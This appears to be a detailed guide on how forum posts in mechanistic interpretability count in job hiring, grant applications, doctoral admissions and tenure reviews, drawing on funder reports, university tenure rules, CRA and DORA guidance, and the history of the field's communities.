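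Jobs were scarce when many of the field's best-known researchers started their careers. In April 2024, Olah and colleagues estimated in *Circuits Updates* that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Seventeen were on Anthropic's team, which had hired ten people during 2023. Both the field and the number of people who want to enter it have grown since then.

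### Comparing two applicants

Suppose Asha and Ben both apply for a junior research job on an interpretability team. Asha is a software tester who has written three LessWrong posts in ten months, working alone in the evenings. One post reports that a published method for steering a model does no better than changing the prompt. Ben is a doctoral student and the second of six authors on a NeurIPS paper about finding circuits.

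A recruiter in a hurry would probably prefer Ben because the conference is familiar, while one who spends a lot of time on LessWrong might prefer Asha. A fair assessor asks both the same questions and decides what a good answer would be before looking at votes or venues.

| Check | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work? | Ask where the ideas came from and who commented on drafts | Read any contribution statement and ask a co-author |
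| Does the result hold? | Rerun one figure with a new random seed | Do the same, since referees seldom run the code |
| Was the comparison fair? | Check that she tuned the published method properly | Check that the team tuned the older methods properly |
| How do they take criticism? | Read the replies to comments | Ask which review most changed the paper |
| Can they engineer? | Set a short task in a large, unfamiliar codebase | Set the same task |
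| What help did they have? | Allow for limited time and computing power | Allow for a supervisor, colleagues and a university cluster |

Suppose checks confirm both applicants' figures. Asha can explain every choice in her posts, and in one of them she withdrew a claim after a reader found a bug. Ben wrote most of the code for evaluating the method, but the idea came from the first author. He answers questions about the paper's weaknesses well. Ben finishes the engineering task comfortably. Asha makes sensible decisions on it but needs help navigating the code.

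If the job involves running experiments on the company's largest models from the first week, Ben is the better choice because of his engineering, which the assessor tested directly. For a fellowship with a mentor and small models, Asha has the stronger case because she has shown that she can choose a question, test it and admit a mistake. Her three posts don't automatically count for more than Ben's one paper, since an assessor learns more from reading her best post closely than from counting posts.

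Ben can probably offer a reference from someone the team knows, but Asha may not be able to. The assessor should contact Ben's referee and should not count the lack of such a reference against Asha. If she can take leave from her job, a paid trial of about four weeks would give the team the same kind of evidence about her.

These checks take about half a day per person, which is reasonable for a shortlist of ten but impossible for 2,200 applications. At the first stage, an assessor might spend ten minutes on each applicant's best piece of work, reading the summary, one main figure and the limitations. Applicants can help by choosing that piece themselves, putting it first, and stating in one sentence what they found and in another what they personally did.

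## Using and judging posts in grant applications

A post can help a funder judge both the applicant and the plan, because it shows what the applicant has already done and where the next experiment would start. Philanthropic funders that specialise in AI safety accept short applications, often from individuals, and many of their evaluators read the forums where such posts appear. Public research funders have longer rules and mostly pay universities and other organisations, so an independent researcher usually needs a host organisation. Some philanthropic funders have published their reasons for individual grants, but public funders have published little about how reviewers apply their rules to informal work.

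### What philanthropic funders ask for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Its technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Individuals can apply for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which pays for study, internships and periods of independent work. Its examples of suitable applicants include a recent physics PhD who wants six months to study machine learning and work on interpretability projects.

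Coefficient Giving asks applicants for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget, a CV of up to two pages and their academic transcripts. It doesn't ask for a separate publication list, so applicants have to list a post in the CV or mention it within the word limits of the proposal or personal statement. Coefficient Giving wants evidence that applicants have thought critically about their plans, which a good post could provide, but its criteria don't mention posts.

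Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. Researchers first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and those invited to continue submitted their research plans, timeline and budget. For a small grant, this and a short video call would usually be enough for a decision. The funder encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply, so a record of safety publications was not required. It was especially eager to fund interpretability research that helped with realistic tasks, and it wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders. A post comparing an interpretability method with a simpler one would therefore have supported an application better than a post about a few more autoencoder features. Open Philanthropy's guide to the research areas linked to hundreds of papers and blog posts, so its staff treated posts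 as part of the literature.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made more than 820 mostly small grants from 2017 onwards, was more explicit about informal work. The first example of a fundable project in its *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday* is spending a few months on an open problem in AI alignment or strategy and producing "a few blog posts or videos". Its call for early 2025 listed independent researchers and writers among those it frequently supported. According to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, an application to the LTFF's parent organisation should take less than two hours to write, and polish isn't important. Evaluators can't learn much from such a short form, so earlier work and references matter more.

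The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it, and EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with new staff. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) invites individuals to apply at any time, expects most grants to be below $150,000 and promises quarterly reports explaining some of them. Giving What We Can notes in *Effective Altruism Funds* that its earlier positive assessment of the LTFF doesn't carry over to the new fund, which it will probably evaluate in early 2027. The LTFF's reports are still the most detailed evidence of how a funder judges posts, but the new fund's staff may judge posts differently.

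The former managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) will distribute up to three quarters of its remaining money, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow (LTFF, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, 2026). An applicant may therefore need only a few evaluators to value a post, if funders trust those evaluators.

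Smaller programmes have different requirements. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, which can pay for exploratory work if the applicant's past accomplishments justify it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, considers only researchers whom established experts have nominated, according to its *Grantmaking* page. A post therefore helps with a FAR.AI grant only if it impresses someone who can nominate its author.

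### Grants that relied partly on posts

The Long-Term Future Fund explained several interpretability grant decisions in its report on grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to study circuits in decision transformers, models that choose their next action from a record of earlier situations, actions and rewards. The evaluator, Thomas Larsen, thought Bloom's write-up of an initial result was solid and had learned something from it about the mechanisms this kind of training produces. Larsen also had a reference that ranked Bloom in the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for alignment researchers.

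Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklmanos received $167,480 to extend a method that looks for a direction in a model's internal states that represents whether a statement is true. Their application wasn't very specific, so Larsen assessed the ideas in their LessWrong post instead. Larsen found the two best ideas reasonable but not amazing, and was concerned that nobody on the team had an established research record, although they had published several papers. Strong references from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and Colin Burns, who had led the original research, made Larsen much more enthusiastic.

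Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, partly on the interpretability of systems trained by trial and error. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of much of Turner's work but thought it was high quality, and he valued Turner's contributions to online discussions and private conversations. He did not assume that a conventional paper was more credible than a post, and he regretted the very academic presentation of some of Turner's earlier theoretical papers because it had led readers to think the results were stronger than they were.

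In all three cases, the evaluator had something besides the post, such as a reference or years of contact with the applicant. MATS fellows who wanted to extend their research in 2024 also needed a mentor's endorsement, along with outside funding, which MATS says generally came from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Visibility on a forum was not enough to predict who received LTFF grants either. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a commenter listed the people they would most like to fund, all of whom wrote interesting posts and comments about AI safety on LessWrong, and wondered why the fund's choices were so different.

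These explanations cover only some of the successful applications. In the same period, 52 recipients of grants worth $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish a report about them. The fund also didn't publish its reasons for individual rejections. Between May 2023 and March 2024, it approved 159 of 825 applications, or 19%. Some of the other 666 may have come from people who had written equally good posts.

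Experts can disagree about the value of a piece of work. In the LTFF's report on that later period, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe two years of support for Logan Smith, at $40,000 every six months. Smith had applied to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, but later worked on sparse autoencoders and co-authored Cunningham's paper. Linchuan Zhang considered the autoencoder research, both by independent researchers and by Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in interpretability in 2023. A senior figure in AI safety who read a draft strongly objected that only Anthropic's article provided enough evidence for other researchers to build on. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it. Only the independent paper went through peer review, so the objection was about the strength of its evidence rather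 than its venue.

In *What generally is your criteria for evaluating opportunities?*, an LTFF manager points out that a project's value is much easier to judge once the project is complete, and is open to grants that reward past work. An applicant with a good post could therefore ask for money to continue the research without presenting it as an entirely new project.

### Public funders' written rules

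The US National Science Foundation (NSF) replaced "publications" with "products" in its biographical sketches in 2013. Under its 2024 proposal guide, applicants can list up to five products closely related to the project and up to five other significant ones. Products must be citable and accessible, and the guide's examples include publications, datasets, software and patents. A public forum post with a date and a permanent address appears to qualify, although the guide doesn't mention posts. A physicist whose papers are all on other subjects could list an interpretability post among the five closely related products.

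NSF also tells applicants not to rely on web links in the project description, because reviewers don't have to open them and a page might change before the review. If a project depends on a result from a post, the description therefore has to include that result in enough detail for a reviewer who never reads the post.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds health research, which could include interpretability work on a model that reads medical scans. Since 2017, NIH has allowed applicants to cite preprints and other interim research products, which it defines as complete, public products that are not final. The citation must give a DOI and state the type of product. An ordinary forum post has no DOI, so it doesn't qualify. A full write-up in a repository that issues DOIs might qualify, but a few paragraphs of early observations probably wouldn't count as complete.

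UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the UK's research councils, uses a narrative CV called the Résumé for Research and Innovation. Applicants describe their contributions to new ideas and methods, to other people's development, to the research community, and to wider society. They can support each description with selected outputs, but don't supply a full list of publications. A post that introduced a method could go under new ideas and methods, and a tutorial that other researchers use would fit under contributions to the research community. UKRI has also signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which opposes judging individual researchers by the journals they publish in.

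NSF and UKRI therefore seem to permit posts, and NIH permits some in another form. But none of the three appears to have published anything on how reviewers weigh a post against a refereed paper. Most reviewers are academics, who may never have assessed a forum post. An applicant with both a post and a paper on the same result should usually cite the paper.

### Should funding depend on work academics can read?

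In 2022, safety researchers outside universities told David Krueger that none of them had the time or motivation to write for machine learning venues. Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and that their funding should depend on producing legible outputs, meaning work that outsiders can read and assess. Krueger made this proposal in one line of a short 2023 post about those conversations, and didn't specify whether an arXiv preprint would be enough or what should happen if a project found nothing worth a paper.

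One critic replied that such a rule would reward researchers for looking successful. They already get grants, jobs and status that way, the critic argued, so they have too little incentive to make real progress that is hard to see. The critic pointed out that academics themselves complain about colleagues who exaggerate their results, chase fashionable topics and split one finding into several papers. Another reader asked what difference it would make to add a dozen safety researchers to the thousands of people whose funding already depends on work that is easy to evaluate. Someone answered that those thousands were not being paid to do the right kinds of work.

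One of Krueger's supporters argued that publication is a public good. The researcher does the work of writing a paper, but other people get most of the benefit, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The critic agreed that communicating with outsiders was worthwhile, but thought that the safety community might already be doing slightly too much of it, and that academics who worked on safety would keep explaining the ideas to their colleagues anyway. The supporter replied that many forum posts were too unclear even for other safety researchers.

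The public-good argument gives funders a good reason to pay for academic writing, but it doesn't follow that every grant should require it. Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF granted Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn research into academic papers after its main findings had appeared on LessWrong. One post analysed a network that solves mazes, and another described activation addition, which steers a language model by adding a direction to its internal states. The grant paid for outside writers so senior researchers wouldn't have to spend much time learning academic conventions.

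The fund's managers hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous and that papers would attract more machine learning researchers. They also wanted to find out whether outside writers could reliably turn good posts into papers. They worried most that better steering could make AI systems more commercially useful and speed up AI development. By the time of the report, the grant had produced two arXiv preprints, at $20,000 each, but Zhang believed that neither had yet appeared in a conference or journal.

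One grant can't show whether this approach works in general, but the approach avoids a problem with Krueger's proposal. A researcher who must produce a paper has a reason to choose a safe question or overstate a weak result. A funder could instead require a public write-up of every project, including those that fail, and offer extra money for a paper once the result looks solid.

### Presenting and checking a post

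Applicants should give evaluators enough information to check the important points quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund reported in 2023 that Matthew Gray, another of its evaluators, considered it a major advantage of interpretability research that others can easily verify and replicate it. Work on small public models is the easiest to verify and replicate, because an evaluator can often rerun it on one computer.

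| Point | What the applicant should write | How an assessor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The main result in one sentence, with a number and a comparison | Find the figure behind the number and see whether the post states the same limits |
| Applicant's part | Who had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text | Ask a co-author or mentor a specific question, such as who chose the controls |
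| Replications | Who repeated the work and on which model, including failures | Read the replication and ask whether its author worked independently |
| Code | A link to a fixed version, with the time and hardware it needs | Rerun one figure from a fresh copy |
| Later use | Two or three works that used the method or data | Search each work for the post and see whether it relies on it or only mentions it |

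For the student in the earlier examples, the entry might read as follows, with invented results:

> Doe, J. (2026). A Copying Mechanism in a Small Language Model. LessWrong, version 2, with DOI. Removing two attention heads cut accuracy on a copying test from 94% to 31%, while removing two random heads cut it to 90%. I designed and ran every experiment; a mentor suggested the model. Another student reran my code on a second model and found a smaller effect. A workshop paper has since used my test set. I would use the grant to find out why the effect is smaller in the second model.

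This is 85 words, or about a third of a 250-word proposal. It mentions the weaker replication because an assessor might find it anyway and it gives a reason for the next project. An assessor with half an hour could rerun the test with several different pairs of random heads. If some of these pairs reduce accuracy almost as much as the two chosen heads, the main claim is doubtful, however many people have cited the post.

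An assessor who can't judge the method should ask a specialist who hasn't worked with the applicant. The assessor should ask what the evidence establishes and what result would change the specialist's mind, rather than whether the work is good. Zhang and the senior researcher, for example, ultimately disagreed about whether a paper gave others enough evidence to build on. An assessor can investigate that by looking at what other researchers did next.

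The entry leaves out the post's score and page views. On LessWrong, votes from users with more karma (points earned from other people's votes) count for more, so a high score may come from fairly few established users. Scores also depend on the topic and on how many people were using the site that month, so they are hard to compare across years. A page view shows only that a person, or possibly an automated program, opened the page, and an assessor usually can't verify the figure. If the post was useful to other researchers, the applicant can name one who reused the code or changed an experiment because of it, and the assessor can ask that person.

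## Using and judging posts in doctoral admissions, faculty hiring and tenure

Universities can consider forum posts when they admit doctoral students, hire faculty or award tenure, but posts usually help most at the start of an academic career. Several computing departments publish their tenure criteria. Admissions and hiring committees publish much less about how they decide, so the evidence about them comes mostly from common practice, professional guidance and individual opinion.

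### Doctoral admissions

In the United States, a committee of professors usually reads applications for a computing doctorate, and a professor who wants to supervise an applicant often strongly influences the decision. In Britain and much of Europe, the prospective supervisor may in effect decide. An application normally contains transcripts, a CV, a statement of purpose and two or three letters of recommendation.

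An applicant can list a post on a CV and use the application statement to explain what question it answered and what they would investigate next. A mentor who watched the project can describe it in a recommendation letter and say which ideas were the applicant's. The applicant can also send the post to a possible supervisor before applying.

Nanda's advice that good public work is the best credential also applies to doctoral applications, and his 2025 guide names a dozen academic labs that work on interpretability. Some of the people who run them know the informal literature well. Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley helped turn Nanda's grokking post into a paper, and Sarah Wiegreffe at Maryland co-wrote the history of the field that cites many posts. Supervisors like these can judge a post directly, but a committee member in another field, such as databases, probably can't and is more likely to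 rely on grades, letters and any refereed paper.

### Nanda's case for and against a doctorate

Nanda gives two main arguments for a doctorate. Students can spend years on a niche topic that no company would fund, and they can learn to set their own research agenda, which is harder at a company where managers choose the direction.

His list of drawbacks is longer. A doctorate takes four to six years that the student could spend gaining experience in an industry lab. Pressure to publish discourages people from admitting the limitations of their work. Supervision varies wildly, the pay is generally terrible, and the student may have to live somewhere they wouldn't have chosen.

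Nanda thinks mentor quality matters most, because individual supervisors and managers differ more from one another than universities do from companies. He advises applicants to talk privately to a supervisor's current students, and to prefer a supervisor who has time for them over a famous one. He also advises enrolled students to consider other options seriously at least every six months and be willing to leave for a better one.

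Nanda thinks his career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get a doctorate. His advice suits people who want to do research and don't mind where they do it. But a faculty job normally requires a doctorate, so a student who leaves in the third year to join a company will find it much harder to have an academic career.

### Faculty hiring

A search committee of professors draws up a shortlist of candidates, who give talks and are interviewed. The department usually votes before a dean approves an offer. A candidate's file typically includes a CV, research and teaching statements, a few selected papers and letters from other researchers. Candidates can cite a post in the research statement as the origin of a line of work, or present it in the talk as an early result that later papers tested.

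Most candidates for faculty jobs have several more years of research experience than doctoral applicants. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, report that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had completed a postdoc, a temporary research job after the doctorate, up from 15% in 2018. The share who came straight from a doctorate fell from 38% to 30%. They attribute the change partly to a shortage of faculty positions. Candidates who spend longer as postdocs have more time to turn their posts into papers, so a search committee has less reason to excuse someone who hasn't.

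Recent appointments show that universities want interpretability researchers. Wiegreffe was due to start as an assistant professor at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, according to the university's *Sarah Wiegreffe Joins UMD’s CS Faculty*. Naomi Saphra, Wiegreffe's co-author on the history, spent three years as a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute before joining Boston University's data science faculty in July 2026 (John, 2026, *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*). Aaron Mueller, who studies the inner workings of language models, is an assistant professor of computer science at Boston University.

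Public CVs offer some evidence of how such people present their work. Wiegreffe's has a "Publications" heading, gives acceptance rates where known, and lists pending submissions under "In Submission", so unrefereed papers appear as work awaiting review. One of these, from 2025, has Mueller, Wiegreffe and Atticus Geiger as equal contributors. A forum post has no acceptance rate and isn't in submission anywhere, so it would need its own heading.

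One CV can't establish a convention for the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe also come from NLP, where refereed papers were already the norm, so their careers are weak evidence about someone who became known through the Alignment Forum. Even a large collection of professors' CVs would have survivorship bias, and it wouldn't show which entries persuaded a committee.

### Guidance from the CRA and DORA

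The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American university departments, laboratories and companies, has advised universities on how to judge computer scientists since 1999. That year, its *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* argued against relying on journal articles alone. This argument helped establish refereed conferences as a respectable alternative, but it did not do the same for unrefereed work.

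The current short version, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), describes rigorously refereed conferences as computing's primary venue. It also lists other high-impact ways to share research, including open-source software, datasets, benchmarks and "early dissemination". It does not define the last phrase, which most naturally means preprints, though a candidate could argue that it covers a research post.

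In their longer guidance, Amato and colleagues accept that researchers in fast-moving areas may need to share ideas on arXiv before review. When a preprint collects more citations than the refereed version, they ask authors to link the two. But they warn that unrefereed preprints, along with papers from predatory journals and fake conferences, can make a dubious record look impressive.

Their advice on software applies well to posts. Download and user numbers are useful, but an expert still has to judge the intellectual contribution, because software can be valuable and popular without one. Similarly, a post may have thousands of readers because it clearly explains someone else's discovery.

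This guidance doesn't bind universities, but it does reach people outside computing. According to Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department sends the short CRA document to the college's tenure committee to help it understand conference papers. An earlier version of the page named the 1999 memo instead. Committee members from other subjects may therefore see "early dissemination" on an official list, just below a statement that refereed conferences come first.

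The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), which UK Research and Innovation has also signed, makes a more general argument. It grew out of a December 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers. It asks universities to publish their criteria for hiring and tenure, and to give a paper's scientific content much more weight than the journal it appeared in. It also asks them to consider all research outputs, such as datasets and software. It doesn't list posts as an example, and the drafters expected the refereed paper to remain central.

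DORA's main target is the journal impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. In machine learning, evaluators more often use the name of a conference as a shortcut. Amato and colleagues call a venue's quality a useful but not definitive guide, since strong venues publish some unimportant papers and weaker ones publish some good ones.

A candidate at a university that has signed DORA can reasonably ask the committee to read a post before dismissing it, but can't use DORA to demand the same credit as for a refereed paper. According to DORA's *Statement on Adherence to the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, the initiative expects the more than 2,000 organisations involved to show how they are meeting their commitment, but it is not a regulator.

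### What tenure rules allow

Four American universities' tenure rules differ considerably in how they treat unrefereed work. Boston University's *Expectations for Successful Candidates for Tenure in Computer Science* (2022) and American University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines* (2023) apply to computer science departments. The University of Virginia's *SDS Promotion and Tenure Policy for Tenure-Track, Tenured, and Academic General Faculty* (2025) covers a school of data science. William & Mary's *Procedures on Tenure, Promotion and Interim Review Processes* (2025, revised March 2026) covers a school that also includes physics.

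| University | Refereed work | Other work that can enter the file | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University | An important sign of quality, alongside citations and expert opinion | Major software, databases and online resources | Counts more if outside experts recognise it and it accompanies refereed papers |
| American University | A primary way to report results | Software and other artifacts; preprints and other unrefereed publications | Artifacts must improve on earlier ones; citations can show a preprint's impact |
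| University of Virginia | No required number of papers | Blogs, GitHub, YouTube, software and data | The candidate has to explain the contribution |
| William & Mary | The main subject of outside review | Software, websites and preprints | The file must state the status of unpublished papers accurately |

Virginia goes furthest by naming blogs. Its typical evidence of research excellence includes using blogs to share insights, methods or tools in ways that contribute to scholarship and society. Explaining a published result on a blog clearly earns a professor credit, but it is less clear whether a result that exists only on a blog counts as research. A candidate would have to argue that it does, and the school invites this by asking candidates to make their own case by the standards of their field. It encourages preprints, public code and DOIs but doesn't require them.

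At Boston, a widely used website for exploring a model's features would fit the phrase "online resources" better than a post about one experiment. The department's wording also favours resources that accompany papers at leading conferences or journals, so a candidate would do better to present a post as part of a published project than as a separate achievement.

The review procedure matters as much as the list of acceptable outputs. A tenure case usually comes in a professor's sixth year. At Virginia's data science school, it goes through two faculty committees, the dean, and the provost, who takes advice from a university-wide committee. The school's committees must base their recommendations on the submitted material, and members may not look for more information. If a candidate leaves out an influential post, a committee member who remembers it can't look it up and add it to the discussion.

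At William & Mary, the candidate's CV must separate refereed from unrefereed publications. At least four outside experts write letters about the candidate's research. The school tells them that the aim is to assess work that peers have already vetted, but the department may also send them websites and preprints. If the department sends a preprint, it must also assess that preprint in its own report. The school-wide committee's attention to optional material depends largely on how the department uses it, so a post that the department never discusses is unlikely to affect the result, even if it is in the file.

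Finding suitable experts can be difficult in a small field. William & Mary and Virginia both want these letters from people who haven't worked closely with the candidate, although they make allowances for people who have only shared a long author list. Amato and colleagues strongly suggest accepting some letters from industry and government researchers. That would help in interpretability, since people at AI companies may know a post's influence best. But William & Mary asks for writers at or above the rank the candidate is seeking, and a researcher at Anthropic has no academic rank.

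### How CSRankings leaves posts out

Departments also care about their reputation, which depends partly on rankings. Emery Berger's *CSRankings*, which is mainly for prospective graduate students, ranks computer science institutions by their professors' papers at selective conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The method assumes that selective conferences are harder to manipulate than citation counts and that their papers are, on average, cited much more.

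According to a copy of CSRankings' *Frequently Asked Questions*, a paper must be at least six pages long, and each of its *N* authors earns 1/*N* of a point. The site adds up the points that a university's professors earn in each area. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the totals in *n* areas, the university's overall score is their geometric mean, after adding 1 to each:

score = [(*c*₁ + 1)(*c*₂ + 1) … (*c*ₙ + 1)]^(1/*n*)

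The grokking paper had five authors, so a professor among them would earn 0.2 points for the ICLR version and nothing for the original post. An article on Anthropic's thread also earns nothing, however many researchers cite it, because the thread isn't a listed conference.

CSRankings also leaves out some prestigious formal work because it takes its data from dblp, a computer science bibliography that, according to the same FAQ, doesn't index *Nature* or *Science*. The people who run dblp choose venues mainly for their relevance to computer science, but also consider whether software can process their publication details. CSRankings omits posts because it counts only a short list of conferences, so their absence isn't a judgement on any particular post.

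One paper makes very little difference to the ranking. If a university has 9 points in machine learning and a paper adds 0.2, its score across all 27 areas rises by about 0.07%, so a department has little reason to reject a good candidate over one missing conference paper. But a professor who publishes only posts and thread articles would never add anything to the score.

The ranking may have more influence through departments' own lists of publication venues. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* (2026) puts an asterisk next to the conferences that CSRankings counts. Its section on AI and machine learning includes dozens of journals and conferences, but no preprint server, forum or company site. The university doesn't describe the list as a tenure standard, but a new professor who consulted it would probably submit a result to NeurIPS before writing a second post about it.

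### What is known about committees' decisions

Written criteria set out what committees may count, but committees can apply them very differently. Nobody seems to have measured how computer science committees weigh a post, or even a preprint, against a refereed paper.

The closest research in computing informed the CRA's 2015 advice, *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (Friedman and Schneider, 2015). According to the Computing Community Consortium, a CRA committee interviewed more than 75 heads of computing and information units in universities and industry over 18 months. The committee then discussed its draft with department chairs and deans. The final advice was to emphasise a small number of high-quality publications or artifacts. The interviews were meant to help the committee understand current practice and draft recommendations, so they don't show how much one post is worth to a candidate.

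Outside computing, *Ten Simple Rules for Recognizing Data and Software Contributions* (2024), a commentary in a computational biology journal, reports that tenure guidelines often mention data and software only in general terms, and that other factors almost always outweigh them in decisions. If committees find it hard to give credit for a dataset that hundreds of people use, they will probably find it even harder to give credit for a forum post.

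At least one case is more encouraging. Paul Gestwicki (2016), a computer science professor, described persuading his department to adopt broader criteria for scholarship. When he came up for tenure or promotion, he added a paragraph or two explaining how any unconventional work met six criteria. As far as he could tell, nobody objected. The new rules protected his work, but his colleagues mostly continued to do conventional research.

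### Why the same post counts for less later

Suppose the student who wrote the post on a copying mechanism starts a doctorate in 2027, finishes in 2032, spends two years as a postdoc, becomes an assistant professor in 2034 and comes up for tenure in about 2040. The post was one of the few pieces of evidence in 2026 that the student could do research, but by 2040 it is 14 years old and reviewers also have everything the student has done since to consider.

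Some departments would exclude the post or expect much more. American University's department judges the work a candidate has done since completing their degree, and the post was written before then. Boston University's department expects national distinction, independence from former mentors, and publications that go significantly beyond doctoral and postdoctoral work.

A tenure case also has different readers from a doctoral application. A prospective supervisor could test the student's understanding in a half-hour conversation and take a chance on someone promising, but a tenure committee has to justify a permanent appointment to a dean and a provost who may know nothing about language models. The mentor whose letter helped with admission is now too close to the candidate to count as an independent expert. Adding a DOI to a post won't solve these problems, since Distill's editors found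 that conservative institutions didn't change their view of web articles even when a journal published them.

An old post can still matter if it started a line of work that others took up. In that case, the best evidence for tenure is the later papers, especially those by researchers who have never worked with the candidate.

### Steps for a candidate

A doctoral applicant can prepare a post in a few days, but a professor needs to start years before the tenure review.

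1. For a doctoral application, present one post as you would for a job or grant, and ask the person who supervised the work for a letter.
2. Before applying for faculty jobs, turn the strongest posts into refereed papers. List each paper first and link the post underneath, so that nobody thinks you are counting the result twice.
3. Put the remaining research posts under a plain heading such as "Unrefereed research". Give the date, version and DOI if there is one. Leave out opinion pieces and short comments.
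4. In the first year of a faculty job, get the written tenure criteria. Ask the chair how the department treated preprints, software and websites in recent cases.
5. Include one post in the file for the mid-term review, usually in the third year. If the committee ignores it, there is still time to write a paper.
6. Keep a record of courses, software and papers that use the post, particularly those by people you don't know.
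7. Suggest outside experts who can assess informal work and meet the university's rules on independence and rank. William & Mary takes at least one name from the candidate's own list.
8. Finish the file before the experts receive it. William & Mary doesn't let candidates add new work while the experts are reading.

In a tenure statement, a short explanation in the style Gestwicki describes might read as follows, with invented details:

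> This 2036 post reports that a common method for finding circuits gives different answers when the prompt is reworded. It has not been refereed. Two groups I have never worked with repeated the test and published their results at conferences. One of them found a smaller effect on larger models. I include the post because it introduced the test and no later paper of mine replaces it.

### Questions for a committee

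To judge a post on its merits, a committee can focus mainly on six questions and ask the outside experts to answer the technical ones.

- **Is this the only record of the contribution?** If a refereed paper reports the same result, count it once and use the post only for extra detail or an earlier date.
- **What kind of contribution is it?** Amato and colleagues distinguish building something new, demonstrating a phenomenon, improving research methods and developing theory. A clear tutorial may do none of these and still deserve credit for teaching or service.
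- **What was the candidate's part?** Ask for a contribution statement, especially for a company article with dozens of authors.
- **Who has tested the claim?** Look for an independent replication or a later project that would have failed if the claim were false.
- **Have any of the outside experts read it?** Send them the version in the file and ask what it added to existing knowledge. If the letter asks only for a general opinion, they may comment only on the refereed papers.
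- **Would we ask this about a conference paper?** If the committee wants to see a replication of the post, it should look for one of the candidate's main NeurIPS paper as well.

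## Judging whether informal publishing draws people in or keeps academics out

Defenders of informal publishing often say it brings newcomers into interpretability, while critics say it keeps academics out. Both can be right, because a self-taught programmer may enter the field through a forum that a linguistics professor has never visited. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. The evidence consists of a history by two participants, organisers' counts of workshop submissions and attendance, and academics' opinions.

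### How two communities came to study the same models

NLP researchers published focused studies of how neural networks handle grammar as early as 2016, but many struggled to find an audience, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Interest grew as language models improved. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference.

The mechanistic interpretability community started in computer vision, which dominated machine learning at the time. More than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Vision researchers usually explained a network's decision with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the decision. Olah has said he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set research on circuits apart from these maps.

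That contrast made sense in vision. But when the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field whose members had studied attention heads and individual neurons for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the newcomers' goals and methods as a direct continuation of that field's work. They do credit the research on induction heads with going further than earlier studies by explaining how pairs of heads work together.

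In their account, the real difference was cultural. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and often worried that language models threatened human existence. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, where NLP researchers rarely appeared. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the other community existed, but the newcomers may have taken their absence for a lack of interest. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began their history in 2021 or 2022, so a beginner could finish one without learning of any earlier work.

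When the mechanistic community began publishing at academic conferences, some NLP researchers complained in public that its findings were not new. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a 2023 paper on controlling models through their internal states, but wrote that the paper failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. The same year, Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was once again time to reinvent probing.

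Probing means training a small classifier on a model's internal states to see whether they contain some piece of information, such as a word's part of speech. NLP researchers had already found that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. A newcomer who reinvents probing without reading this work may make the same mistake. NLP researchers had also been making sparse, more readable versions of word representations since 2018, four years before the forum post that introduced sparse autoencoders to the mechanistic community.

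Informal publishing is not clearly to blame for these omissions. The paper that Belinkov criticised was an arXiv preprint, and ACL puts its papers online for free, so the authors could have found the earlier work but had not read it. A referee from NLP might have caught the omission, which went uncorrected in the preprint.

Despite the friction, many NLP researchers started calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this was partly because the label attracted students and grants. They quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, as saying in 2024 that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. By then the term could mean research on causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, the work of one community, or interpretability as a whole.

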